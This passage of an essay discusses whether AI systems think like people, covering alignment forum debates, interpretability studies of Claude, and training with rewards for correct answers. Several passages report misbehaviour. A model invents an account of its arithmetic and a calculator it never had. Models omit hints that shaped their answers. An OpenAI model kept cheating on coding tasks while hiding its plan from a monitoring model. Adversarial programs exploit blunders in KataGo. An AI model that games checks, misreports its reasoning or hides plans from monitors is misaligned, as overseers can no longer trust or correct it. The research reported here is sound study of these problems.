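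The two were using different senses of "human-like". The predictor would behave like the people whose text it predicts, and its representations would include human concepts, in the heads of the simulated people. But its own algorithm, a search through all programs, would not resemble anything a person does. The predictor is also an extreme case of the worry behind the vault, because its human concepts would be buried in a simulation of physics, where a translator might need a very long program to find them.

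So dxu is right that Cannell's original conditions prove too much. But Cannell's later summary adds efficiency as a condition, saying that physics permits only a narrow set of efficient solutions and that brains and networks both end up in it. A predictor with unlimited computing power doesn't need to be efficient, so it is not a counterexample to this version of the claim.

The limit on computation only makes a difference if it is strict. Levin's measure, which adds the logarithm of the running time to a program's length, would barely penalise simulating the world, since even 10⁶⁰ steps add only about 200 bits. A network with a fixed number of layers can't run such a simulation, so it has to find regularities that take less computation. Human concepts are candidates, but the regularities that are easiest for a network to compute may be different, for the same reason that the calculator works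 out a sum that a person would recall from memory.

Cannell himself describes one such difference in *All of jacob_cannell's Comments + Replies*. An artificial network can use the same weights in many places, as convolutional networks do with their filters, but he says brains can't take much advantage of this. He adds that sharing weights works best for things close to physics, whose simple patterns repeat everywhere, and is less useful for language and factual knowledge. If he is right, brains and artificial networks face more similar constraints when they store knowledge about the world than when they process raw sensations.

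Cannell and dxu also disagreed about what would count as evidence. Cannell pointed to research on sparse coding, a theory that explains the response patterns of early visual cortex by supposing that few neurons are active at once. Artificial networks that use sparse coding develop similar patterns. But dxu thought a shared way of encoding inputs didn't show that brains and artificial networks have the same concepts, just as two libraries can shelve different books by the same system.

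Alignment writers have also disputed how far different learners agree about simplicity. In another discussion, dxu argued that measures of simplicity can in principle disagree greatly, but that nearly all those a physical system could implement would agree on which *goals* are natural and which are contrived. keith_wynroe disagreed, arguing that two measures may produce very different preferences even if a short program can translate between them. As dxu stated it, the claim was a conjecture, like Minsky's similar claim about counting.

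### Alien children on Earth

Cannell had a further argument specific to language models. In *distillation*, engineers train one network on the outputs of another, and the second network takes on much of what the first has learned. Cannell regards language models as distillations of the human brain, with text as the output they learn from. In his view, the training data determine what a network computes, and a language model's training data are human thought.

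Critics said that the data are only an *expression* of human thought, and that most thoughts never reach language. One observed that otherwise nobody would struggle to put a thought into words. Training on text also differs technically from distillation, in which engineers usually give the new network the full set of probabilities that the old one assigned to each possible answer, as Muttenthaler and colleagues did with their teacher model. A text contains only the words its author chose, not how likely the alternatives were.

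Another participant asked Cannell whether aliens intelligent enough to have built an industrial civilisation would be more alien than language models. Cannell said that they obviously would. The participant then imagined people raising alien infants on Earth, in an orphanage where they had to watch television, read the internet and play video games. He or she thought that these children would be more like us than any language model, because every argument that similar learning produces similar minds applied even more strongly to them.

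Cannell, who had at first overlooked the orphanage, agreed that the children would turn out as "mostly earthlings in alien bodies", provided their brains were about the size of ours and had evolved in a roughly similar way. But he didn't accept the ranking. He thinks of minds as something like software that culture installs, so a language model and an alien child would both be running human software on unfamiliar hardware, and which was stranger would depend on the details.

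Experiments can address the question behind this exchange of how much of a mind comes from its data and how much from the learner. Researchers can give different learners the same data, or one learner different data. In the clock experiments, Zhong and colleagues changed the networks' attention and found that they used different methods for the same sums, which counts against the view that data determine everything. *LLM in context learning as approximating Solomonoff* describes a result that supports Cannell instead. Researchers at Google DeepMind trained a transformer on the outputs of random programs to approximate Solomonoff's predictor, and what it learned carried over well to simpler artificial sequences. So the same kind of network that learns to write like a person from human text can become quite unlike a person when trained on other data.

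### How closely the machine copies

Bensinger thinks an AI system, such as a language model, can model people without resembling them, just as a weather program can model clouds without resembling a cloud. Nobody confuses the program with the weather, he says, but it is easy to confuse an AI system with the people it models, because both are intelligent. He thinks most ways to imitate people extremely well are complicated and alien processes.

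Soares discussed the point at length with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky summarised the exchange in *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (2023), which Soares reviewed. They imagined a model about 1,000 times the size of GPT-3, trained to predict text until it could do original alignment research. Developers would then use about ten rounds of reinforcement learning to make it act exactly as one particular researcher would. Karnofsky chose this example because it seemed unusually safe. Both agreed that a perfect copy of a decent researcher would be safe.

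According to the summary, the less detailed the imitation, the more room a model has to reach human-like end products through "very alien intermediate steps". In the multiplication example, a network that has to reproduce only 1,692 can use any method that produces it. If it must also write 282 and 1,410, it has fewer options, though it could still find 282 by repeated addition.

Soares also doubted that the copy would stay faithful once the research went beyond anything in the training data. Suppose the model is imitating Alice, a researcher who studies the individual neurons of a network. While she examines one neuron after another, the model can predict her from shallow patterns. After the last neuron, she has to decide what to do next. A model that has learned only shallow patterns might predict that she will examine the first neuron again. To predict her well, it needs general habits,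 such as asking what the work is for, looking for obstacles and gathering whatever is useful for many purposes.

Those habits appear throughout human behaviour, so a model has many examples to learn from. Alice's scruples are harder to learn. She doesn't murder strangers for their money, but a person who secretly wanted to conquer the world wouldn't either, because such murders would be a poor way to do it. Her behaviour fits both explanations, just as the stationery orders fit many prices. Soares expected that a model doing novel research would notice and correct errors in its general habits, because they would hinder the work, but that nothing similar would correct its errors about scruples. He was about 85 percent confident that this difficulty was real. Karnofsky thought it possible but much less likely, at least for some ways of training a model.

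The argument about Alice ends in claims about goals, but it starts from the premise that some parts of human thought are much easier to pick up from behaviour than others. This premise could be true even if Cannell is right that models pick up a great deal.

The dispute also leads to what might be called the anthropomorphic AI dilemma. It is hard to see how an AI that thinks the way people do could achieve things far beyond them, but if it achieves them by thinking in other ways, we can infer little about it from what we know of people. Christiano's answer to Yudkowsky suggests a way out, since speed and low cost can produce superhuman results from fairly ordinary thinking. A thousand copies of a good researcher, each working ten times as fast as a person, would do 10,000 years of research in one year.

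Bensinger would probably reply that a large enough difference in degree can become a difference in kind. He notes that people can barely multiply two small numbers in their heads, whereas a machine could in principle hold thousands of complicated mathematical structures in working memory at once. Some discoveries might require seeing the connections among all of those structures directly, and a thousand fast researchers would still each have a human working memory. So Christiano's solution may work for a long time, but perhaps not for a system that is superhuman in every respect.

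### The mask and the actor

Alignment writers also disagree about what does the thinking when a language model imitates someone. They often call the imitated character the mask and whatever produces it the actor. In a debate with dxu, the user simon argued that there is no actor with a mind of its own. In simon's view, the network builds a temporary model of a character and reads the next word from it, and all the network's apparent intelligence belongs to that model. By analogy, a data centre that runs a chatbot could also run quite different programs, but that doesn't imply that the data centre has hidden thoughts.

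But dxu argued that to reliably name the best move in a chess position, a system must carry out something like a search, whichever character is supposed to be speaking. dxu also denied that training a network to predict text directly influences how such an internal search works. If so, the network might look perfectly human and still reach its answers by non-human means.

In the end simon accepted that the machinery that generates the characters could in principle have aims of its own, but considered this unlikely because extra aims wouldn't improve its predictions. This is an argument from regularisation, which should remove whatever uses capacity without lowering the loss. It is a reasonable argument against hidden aims, but it doesn't apply to non-human methods, because an alien way of finding chess moves may need the least capacity.

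### Whether alien thinking means disaster

Cannell ended his exchange with dxu by conceding that even if networks and brains converge on the same representations, alignment doesn't follow. People have very similar brains, he wrote, and are clearly not all aligned with one another. Two ideal predictors could share exactly the same model of the world and still fight to the death because they had different goals. He still found it hopeful that models can learn the plans and value judgements in human text, and that developers can choose the text.

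Alignment writers also disagree about whether a mind that thinks in alien ways must be dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares brought the pessimistic view to a wider public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They stress that developers grow AI systems rather than design them, and expect the result to be a mind with strange preferences that nobody chose. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith answered that alienness alone doesn't show that catastrophe will follow. In his view, safety requires that a system follow instructions safely in the situations that matter, and a system with quite unfamiliar motives may still do so.

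Evidence from image networks supports both sides. Many of these networks use cues that no person would use and still label ordinary photographs correctly, which fits Carlsmith's argument. But they fail on a cow at the beach, or when someone tampers with the pixels, and people can't easily predict those failures because people don't use the same cues. An alien way of thinking therefore makes it harder to know in advance which situations are safe. How much this matters depends on how much the situations a powerful system later faces differ from the ones in which its developers tested it. Yudkowsky and his colleagues expect them to be very different, because a system that does new science is by definition doing something that isn't in its training data.

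The problem of reading a system's thoughts from its words came up again in the comments on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*. The essay had used a conversation with Anthropic's model Claude as evidence against Yudkowsky's claim that nobody knows how to make an AI care about things in the world rather than about its own inputs. A commenter objected that the conversation couldn't show whether Claude's stated preference was about the world or about its inputs. The author denied having misunderstood Yudkowsky but decided to remove the passage, and still found the argument for danger weak. The commenter's objection makes the same point as the example of the diamond and the camera, but applies it to a system that now exists and that people can ask what it wants.

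### Predictions that experiments could test

Some of these disagreements are about what training does to a network, and the participants occasionally made them precise enough to test. Ebenezer Dukakis, another of dxu's opponents, used Occam's razor to make the most direct argument in the dispute that simplicity favours human-like concepts. Dukakis argued that a model trained on huge amounts of English needs a reliable way to translate its concepts into English words, and that the simplest way to have one is for its concepts to resemble an English speaker's.

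He and dxu were discussing an imaginary model so powerful that it predicts text by simulating the world at the level of fundamental physics. Dukakis tried to make dxu's worry concrete. A model might learn human concepts early in training because they are an approximation that needs little capacity, then replace them once it has the capacity for something more exact. He thought this would happen very late, if at all, and that the resulting failures would be fairly obvious.

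Researchers can check for such forgetting by looking for human concepts at successive stages of training, as McGrath and colleagues did with AlphaZero. AlphaZero still had human concepts after it had become far stronger than any person, which favours Dukakis's view. But it had far too little capacity to do without approximations, so the result doesn't show whether a system with enough capacity would keep those concepts.

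The other testable question is whether imitation continues to shape a model once developers start rewarding it for correct answers. In 2024, OpenAI introduced o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. Afterwards, dxu wrote that training with such rewards "basically obviates" any safety argument that relies on imitation. Mark Xu, who co-wrote ARC's report on the vault, thought that too strong. He argued that if a model first learns human strategies from text, rewards will encourage it to combine them productively, and the result should be very different from a model that learned from rewards alone. He granted that the rewards may also encourage strategies that people can't follow.

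Bogdan Ionut Cirstea thought that whether a model stays human-like depends on how efficiently reinforcement learning changes its internals. He said it had so far been very bad at changing them, and had mostly made models more reliable at using what they already had. If that remains true as developers spend more on reinforcement learning, the human-like parts of a model should survive. Otherwise, Cannell's argument from distillation will apply only to the training before reinforcement learning begins.

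## Language models trained on human text and then on results, since 2023

A base model learns by predicting text. At each point in its training data it gives a probability to every possible next token, and its loss there is

loss = −log P(the token that actually came next)

Under this rule, human mistakes count as right answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95 percent of pupils write 47 × 36 = 1,692 in their homework and 5 percent forget to carry and write 1,652. A model that assigns each answer a probability equal to its frequency has an average loss of about 0.20 (with natural logarithms). A model that puts 99.9 percent on the correct answer and the rest on 1,652 has an average loss of about 0.35. A good predictor therefore has to assign probability to the errors people make, and one way to predict those errors is to represent the forgotten carry.

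Predicting text can be much harder than writing it. A textbook might contain the line 8,633 = 89 × 97. The writer only had to pick two primes and multiply them, but a model reading from left to right sees 8,633 first and has to factorise it to predict the rest. Yudkowsky made this point in 2023 using lists of products like this one. A historian may also have spent a week on a sentence, while the model has to predict each token with a fixed number of layers. And one network has to predict nurses, chess champions and ten-year-olds, and work out from a few lines which of them is writing. No writer can do all this, so a perfect predictor would sometimes have to think in ways that none of the writers do.

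### Answers in psychology experiments

The largest comparison of behaviour is *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, by Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026). They assembled Psych-201, a collection of written transcripts from psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and about 25.9 million responses. In one transcript, the participant has to press E if a string of letters is an English word and R if it isn't. The participant accepts "bloodshed", rejects "westscheme" and wrongly rejects "seaplane".

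A model reads each transcript up to a response, and its score depends on the probability it gives to the participant's actual response. A model that put all its probability on people recognising "seaplane" would score badly. The best one, the base model Qwen2.5-72B, had an average loss of 1.557, equivalent to giving that response a probability of about 21 percent. That is better than it sounds, because some of the experiments allow far more than two answers.

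Binz and colleagues compared base models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families with their post-trained versions. Newer base models predicted human behaviour better than older ones. Post-training made the predictions worse in almost every comparison, whether it taught the model to follow instructions, to reason or to handle images.

The researchers express the damage as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the individual scores. It averaged 0.11 for instruction-following, 0.14 for reasoning and 0.07 for images. In the Qwen series, the instruction-following figure rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

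These effects are small, since psychologists conventionally call even a d of 0.2 small. If both models' scores follow bell curves of equal width, a d of 0.16 means that a randomly chosen score from the base model beats one from the post-trained model about 54.5 percent of the time. The result is interesting because it is so consistent, and because the effect keeps growing in the one series with four generations.

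Post-trained models might have a higher loss when predicting human choices simply because their answers vary less, while people are noisy. Suppose 70 percent of people choose A and 30 percent choose B. A model that predicts 70 and 30 percent has an average loss of 0.61, and one that predicts 95 and 5 percent has a loss of 0.93, although both give A the higher probability. If reduced variety were the only cause, post-trained models would still predict a participant's choice correctly as often as base models do. Binz and colleagues checked this on tasks with a fixed set of options and found that post-trained models were correct less often, so reduced variety may contribute but can't be the only cause.

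The main test's use of plain transcripts doesn't explain the post-trained models' worse results either. These models usually receive text laid out as a chat, but they did even worse with that layout.

Post-training reduced the models' similarity to people most in experiments on language and reasoning. For reasoning, Binz and colleagues suggest that base models pick up people's rules of thumb, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. A standard example of such a rule failing is the problem in which a bat and a ball cost 1.10 euros together and the bat costs 1 euro more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents. The correct answer is 5 cents, which is what a company selling an assistant wants it to say.

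Some earlier studies that Binz and colleagues cite fit this account. Hagendorff and colleagues (2023) found that language models developed human-like intuitive errors, which disappeared in ChatGPT. But a push towards correctness can't explain all the findings, because Cheung and colleagues (2025) found that models show some biases in moral decisions more strongly than people do.

Post-training can also have the opposite effect. After further training on human responses from Psych-101, the smaller predecessor of Psych-201, the language model Centaur predicted people's responses in new experiments better than before, with an average d of 0.28 (standard error 0.10). So post-training moves a model towards the answers it rewards, which for Centaur were people's actual answers and for an assistant are mostly answers that are correct or that users like.

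Centaur's success is only in predicting behaviour, and it isn't clear that models capture how any particular person behaves. Telling a model the participant's age, nationality and education hardly changed its predictions (d between −0.02 and 0.02).

All of this evidence comes from openly available models. The companies behind the most capable systems mostly keep their base models private, so outsiders can't make the same comparison for those systems.

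### Likeness to brains

Researchers usually compare language models with brains by scanning people while they read or listen to a text, then applying the weighted-sum method of Yamins and colleagues. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* reviews 25 studies from 2023 to 2025, nearly all of which used this method. Larger and better models tend to predict brain activity more accurately. In one of the studies, by Antonello and colleagues, each doubling of model size improved the fit by about the same amount.

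However, larger models also have wider layers, and a weighted sum can do better simply because it has more numbers to combine. Lin and colleagues therefore compared trained models with untrained ones of the same size and design, and counted only what training had added. The larger models' advantage then shrank or reversed.

Hosseini and colleagues found that training on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a growing child, already brought a model close to its best fit to brain activity. Models trained on billions of words were better at predicting text but hardly any better at predicting brain activity. Linsley and colleagues found something similar for image networks, but the fit to neurons then declined.

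The review's evidence on post-training seems to differ from Binz and colleagues' evidence. Across 25 models, instruction tuning (training a model to follow instructions) improved the fit to brains by an average of 6 percent. A second study also found an improvement, while a third found no significant benefit among models of equal size. One reason for the difference may be that a model's middle layers usually match brains best, while its behaviour depends on the last layer's output. Another possible reason is that most of the reviewed models date from the time of Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 or earlier, and post-training hardly affected behaviour in those two generations either.

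Vision models provide weak evidence in the other direction. *Scale-Invariance Drives Convergence in AI and Brain Representations* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared 60 of them with brain scans. The models that best matched a visual area specialised for bodies had learned from language as well as pictures and had not been fine-tuned.

A single score for the whole brain doesn't show which parts of meaning a model shares with people. In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, Hong, Shao and Feng (2026) therefore divided meaning into ten dimensions, including space, time, emotion, causality and animacy (how far a word suggests something alive). Twenty people and five models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, rated 766 Chinese nouns and verbs on each dimension. The words came from eight stories. One person had told the stories while a scanner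 recorded their brain's magnetic fields, and 22 others had listened in a scanner.

A listener's brain activity partly follows the speaker's, and Hong and colleagues tested how much of this link the ratings could explain. The models' ratings explained as much as the human ratings did. To find out whether they explained the same part, the researchers calculated

overlap = variance explained by human ratings ÷ variance explained by human and model ratings together

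If human ratings explain 4 percent of the variance, and adding a model's emotion ratings raises this to 5 percent, the overlap is 0.8. The overlap increased from the smallest model to the largest on eight of the ten dimensions, but not on emotion or causality. When Hong and colleagues compared the ratings directly, without the brain data, the exceptions were emotion and animacy.

Emotion is the only dimension that failed to improve on both measures. Hong and colleagues think this is because people learn about emotions through their bodies and relationships, which text only partly conveys. That is plausible, but emotion was also the only dimension rated from negative to positive instead of low to high, which might matter. The overlap score is also a slightly odd measure of likeness, because it falls when a model's ratings predict something about human brains that human ratings miss. A low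 score therefore doesn't show that the model is wrong about people.

The trend with size is also shaky. It is based on only five models, which the researchers ranked by outside estimates because OpenAI hasn't published their sizes. The study compared the models' ratings of words, not their internal activity, so it is only indirect evidence about representations.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They broke the model's activity into features, patterns that each respond to something a person can name, and identified which features influenced which others.

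The model follows two routes at once. One estimates the sum, adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get a number near 92. The other finds only the last digit, using the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The model then combines the two results to get 95, the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5.

People also memorise the sums of single digits, but the model never carries. The school method goes from right to left because the tens depend on whether the ones add up to more than 9. Carrying takes several steps in a row, whereas a network with a fixed number of layers is better suited to working out an estimate and the last digit in parallel.

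The last-digit feature is also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. It was active when the model predicted the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The volume number plus 1959 gives the year, 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. The network was reusing one learned part for quite different purposes, as Minsky would have expected of any mind with limited resources.

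The researchers then asked the model how it had arrived at 95. It answered that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the usual human method but not the one it had used. The researchers think the model learned to explain addition from people's explanations in its training text, and separately learned to do addition by whatever method lowered the loss.

People also give inaccurate accounts of their own thinking, as the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache point out when they discuss the addition result in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). In experiments on "choice blindness", for example, experimenters secretly swap the photograph a person has chosen for the one they rejected, and many people then explain why they preferred the rejected one. Models and people therefore both misdescribe their own thinking, although in the addition case the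 model's thinking does differ from a person's.

Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally, describes another parallel method. To work out a month, a model places numbers on several circles and adds on each circle separately. For 6 + 8, the circle of five, where counting restarts after every five numbers, gives 1 + 3 = 4. The circle of ten also gives 4, and the circles together identify 14. This is much like the clock arithmetic that small networks had learned.

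Some of Claude's other methods look more human. One prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure and pain in the upper abdomen, and asked which one other symptom to check for. Claude 3.5 Haiku suggested disturbed vision. Its features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the prompt never mentioned the condition. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model instead suggested asking about appetite, which fits gallbladder trouble, another possibility it had represented. A doctor might well reason in the same order, from symptoms to a possible diagnosis to the next symptom to check. In a less straightforward case, the researchers found many rules of thumb operating in parallel, some more medically sound than others.

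### A workspace that nobody designed

People can put some of their thoughts into words, but most of what their brains do is inaccessible to them. Global workspace theory explains the difference by supposing that the brain's many specialised processors work separately but can all use the contents of a shared workspace. Only what enters the workspace is available for speech and deliberate reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5.

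They began with the contents a model could put into words. For a given layer, they calculated how a tiny change in activity there would alter the activity in the last layer, now or later in the text. The effect depends on the context, so they averaged it over a thousand prompts:

J = average of (change in final activity ÷ change in activity at this layer)

The Jacobian lens uses J to find a direction for each token. Activity along that direction makes the model generally more disposed to produce the token. The J-space consists of mixtures of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, and never accounts for more than 10 percent of the variation in a layer's activity.

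In one test, the model had to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. In the middle of the network, the lens showed "nine" and later "seven", though neither word appeared in the output. In another test, the model had to think of a sport. "Soccer" appeared in the J-space, and the model answered "Soccer". When the researchers swapped that direction for "Rugby", it answered "Rugby".

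The researchers tested whether swapping any part of the model's activity that encodes the sport would work. They divided the representation of each concept into the part inside the J-space, about 6 or 7 percent of its variation, and the rest. Swapping the J-space part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for swapping the rest.

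The J-space also seems to matter for only some tasks. When the researchers changed "Spanish" to "French" in the J-space while the model was reading a Spanish passage, it identified the language as French and gave the franc as the old currency, but it could still continue the passage in Spanish. Anthropic reports that when researchers blocked the whole J-space, Claude still interacted normally but lost its higher-order cognitive functions.

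The network developed this division without being designed or explicitly trained to do so. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a common format is useful because a network can write a result once and use it in many later computations. If that explains the division, this is a case of convergence in algorithm, at least in how the work is organised, and the same explanation would apply to other learners. But the model also learned from text by people who report their thoughts in words, which may favour a workspace built around words. Finding a workspace in a network trained without human text would be stronger evidence of convergence.

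Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces invited comments from Dehaene and Naccache, who helped to develop the brain version of global workspace theory. They call the finding a landmark but also see several differences from the brain.

In people, a stimulus enters the workspace abruptly. The activity it causes dies away if the stimulus is just below a threshold but spreads across the brain if it is just above, which the theory calls ignition. Dehaene and Naccache found that Gurnee and colleagues hadn't fully demonstrated ignition in a model, and proposed showing a model images of gradually increasing contrast to see whether the J-space switches on suddenly. In analyses that Gurnee's team added later, ambiguous evidence stayed ambiguous in early layers and was then quickly resolved into one interpretation in the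 J-space. This resembles ignition, but the analyses were not the test that Dehaene and Naccache had proposed.

The later analyses found that the J-space can hold about six separate ideas, compared with three or four in most estimates of human working memory. It can hold about 25 active concepts, but many of these are different words for aspects of the same thing. The model did somewhat worse when it had to keep a concept active while doing arithmetic, but it is unclear whether its limits are like those of people.

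The other differences are in the mechanism. The theory predicts special neurons with long connections, whereas the J-space uses the same units as the model's other processing. The brain's workspace keeps itself active through loops, but in a transformer activity passes through the layers once for each token. Dehaene and Naccache allow that successive layers might play the role of successive moments, and that a model that reads its own output has a kind of loop.

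Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge several of these differences. They also note that the lens detects only concepts that correspond to a single token, and that not all neuroscientists accept the global workspace theory. Anyone who rejects that theory has less reason to regard the J-space as human-like. Hugging Face's *J-Space* independently reproduces a small example on an open model, and concludes that the work does not show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

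### Rewarding only the answer

Reasoning models go through a further stage of training, and in its simplest version a program checks only the final answer:

reward = 1 if the final answer is right, 0 if it is wrong

The intermediate steps the model writes out don't appear in this formula. When an attempt succeeds, training tends to make everything in it more likely, including detours, private abbreviations and arguments that don't support the conclusion. Two ways of reasoning earn the same reward if they succeed equally often.

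The steps stay readable mainly because the model starts out writing like a person. Developers often reinforce this with a penalty for moving away from the starting point:

total = reward − β × log(P_new / P_start)

Here P_new and P_start are the probabilities that the current model and the starting model give to the text. The penalty regularises the model towards human text, but works only while it outweighs the gain from departing from it. Suppose the model solves 85 percent of problems in plain English with no penalty, and 90 percent in a private shorthand with a log ratio of 20. With β = 0.01, the shorthand scores 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70, which is worse than English at 0.85. Reducing β to 0.001 raises the shorthand's score to 0.88, which is better than English. Some developers omit the penalty.

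In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its model R1-Zero directly from a base model, with rewards for correct answers and for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right places. The model became far better at competition mathematics, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. For its successor, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the reasoning more readable but the model slightly less accurate.

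A model's written steps may be readable without being the ones that produced its answer. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote out how it took the square root of 0.64, the tracing method showed that it had used the root of 64, as it wrote. For the cosine of 23,423, it wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have, and it seems to have guessed. When the user suggested an answer to a similar problem, the model chose steps that would lead to that answer.

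Reasoning models also often fail to mention what influenced their answers. In 2025, Anthropic researchers added hints to questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning about 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 about 39 percent. Further training on results at first made models mention the hints more often, but the improvement soon levelled off.

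Rewarding good reasoning as well as good answers can change what a model writes without changing what it does. Researchers at OpenAI tried something like this in 2025 with a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and often stated its plan to do so in its reasoning. They penalised it whenever a second model spotted such a plan. The model went on cheating but stopped writing the plan down, which showed that it could choose to cheat without putting the plan in its written reasoning.

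The Jacobian lens can reveal some of what a model's written reasoning leaves out. When Claude read fabricated search results, words such as "fake" and "fraud" appeared in the J-space even when the model didn't use them in its output. But the lens finds these judgements only because the model still represents them in a form close to human words. Rewarding correct answers doesn't ensure that the model keeps this form or writes readable reasoning steps. If a model began to reason with concepts that no single token expresses, the lens in its basic form could miss them.

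## Which tasks are easy and hard for machines and for people, 2022 to 2026

An AI system's errors are easier to observe than its internal activity, so people often judge how a machine thinks by what it finds hard. The argument usually runs like this:

1. Machines and people use different algorithms.
2. Different algorithms make different operations cheap, which is why a basic calculator circuit adds repeatedly where a person recalls a product.
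3. Machines and people therefore find different tasks hard.
4. A task's difficulty for people is therefore a poor guide to whether a machine will succeed at it.

Moravec's paradox was an early example of the third step of the argument. But that step doesn't strictly follow from the second, because some tasks are hard by any method. If every step of a task has to succeed, and each does so 99 percent of the time, a ten-step task succeeds 90 percent of the time and a hundred-step task 37 percent. The longer task could therefore be harder for both a person and a machine, even if they took completely different steps.

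Differences in what people and machines find hard are also unreliable evidence that they think differently. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of research on a family of puzzle tests, notes that AI systems do well on tasks people find difficult and fail on tasks people find easy. It infers that the systems rely on surface features instead of the abstract reasoning that people use. But a person doing long division in their head will fail at problems they could easily do on paper, even though they use the same algorithm. Memory, practice and how a task is presented can all change how hard it is.

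### Likely answers are easier

One way to test the argument is to predict a machine's difficulties from its training and then look for them. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) did this for language models in *Embers of Autoregression*. Griffiths, one of the co-authors, had earlier explained human thinking by the limits people face, and the team applied the same approach to a system whose main task is to predict the next word of Internet text. They expected such a system to do better when the correct answer is likely text, even on tasks where likelihood should not matter.

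One of their tasks was to decode a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words, but only 13 percent when it was unlikely.

The size of the shift mattered too. A shift of 13 is over 100 times more common online than a shift of 12, because some online communities use it. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" when the shift was 13, but when the shift was 12 it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." It could also multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but it got the wrong answer when the numbers were 7/5 and 31.

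People also guess likely words when they decode a message, and they find familiar conversions easier, so sensitivity to likelihood is not in itself inhuman. The form of the error is stronger evidence of a difference, because a person who miscounted a few letters would produce a misspelt version of the right sentence rather than a fluent sentence about something else.

Writing out the steps made models' accuracy depend less on how likely the answer was, but did not remove the effect. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, found that models decoding ciphers step by step were still substantially more accurate when the answer was likely. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, found the same pattern in OpenAI's reasoning model o1, whose accuracy on the cipher ranged from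 47 percent for the least likely answers to 92 percent for the most likely.

Rewarding correct answers therefore made the model much better but did not erase the influence of its earlier training, as one would expect if both kinds of training shape a system. These models are at least two years old, and current ones may decode such ciphers almost perfectly. If so, their accuracy could not show whether the effect persists.

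### Errors on easy questions

The fourth step of the argument can fail in two ways. How hard a question is for people might not predict whether a machine will get it right, or it might predict this on average but not reliably for any particular question. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues found the second pattern in several families of language models (*Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable*, *Nature*, 2024). The models generally did better on questions that were easy for people, but even the larger models with more training to follow instructions made some mistakes on even the easiest questions.

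Suppose a model correctly answers 97 percent of the questions people find easy and 60 percent of those they find hard. Human difficulty predicts the model's success quite well, but a user who checks only the answers to hard questions will miss 30 errors in every 1,000 easy ones. In Universitat Politècnica de València's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, the co-author José Hernández-Orallo describes this mismatch between people's expectations and models' performance as one of the main concerns about reliability. The errors are also hard to spot. Andreas Kaltenbrunner, who leads a research group on AI and data, told Science Media Centre Spain that the models tended to give plausible wrong answers instead of avoiding the question.

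Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of similar failures by newer models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they call these examples anecdotal. An occasional error on an easy question isn't evidence of a different algorithm, since people make careless mistakes too. Repeated errors on the same easy questions would be better evidence.

Models can also misjudge what people find hard. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), models estimated the difficulty of exam questions without seeing any students' answers. Larger models and reasoning models weren't reliably better, and advanced models overestimated what students could do. The models' estimates agreed more with one another than with the questions' actual difficulty for students. This is convergence among AI systems without convergence on humans, although it concerns their judgements of difficulty, not their own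 mistakes.

### The Go program that amateurs can beat

KataGo, an open-source Go program, is far stronger than any person but can be led into serious blunders. Like AlphaZero, it learned mainly by playing against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs specifically to defeat it, and these won more than 97 percent of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The programs won by provoking blunders rather than by playing Go well, and human experts could learn to do the same without a computer's help.

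Most of the successful attacks exploited KataGo's handling of ring-shaped groups of stones. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) states that amateurs easily learn to recognise these shapes and that the defence is easy to explain to a novice. Self-play taught AlphaZero many human chess concepts but failed to teach KataGo this simple Go concept.

Tseng and colleagues tested three defences:

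- KataGo's developer had been adding positions from the attack to its training since December 2022. The updated versions beat the original attacker, but a newly trained one won 56 percent of its games against the version from May 2024. KataGo was examining 65,536 positions per move in those games, about a thousand times as many as it needs to play at a superhuman level.
- The researchers put KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and KataGo learned to defend against them. A fresh attacker then won 81 percent of its games, using less than 5 percent of the computation that had gone into the defence. KataGo was examining 512 positions per move.
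- They replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. The new program reached professional level and still lost to the same kind of attack.

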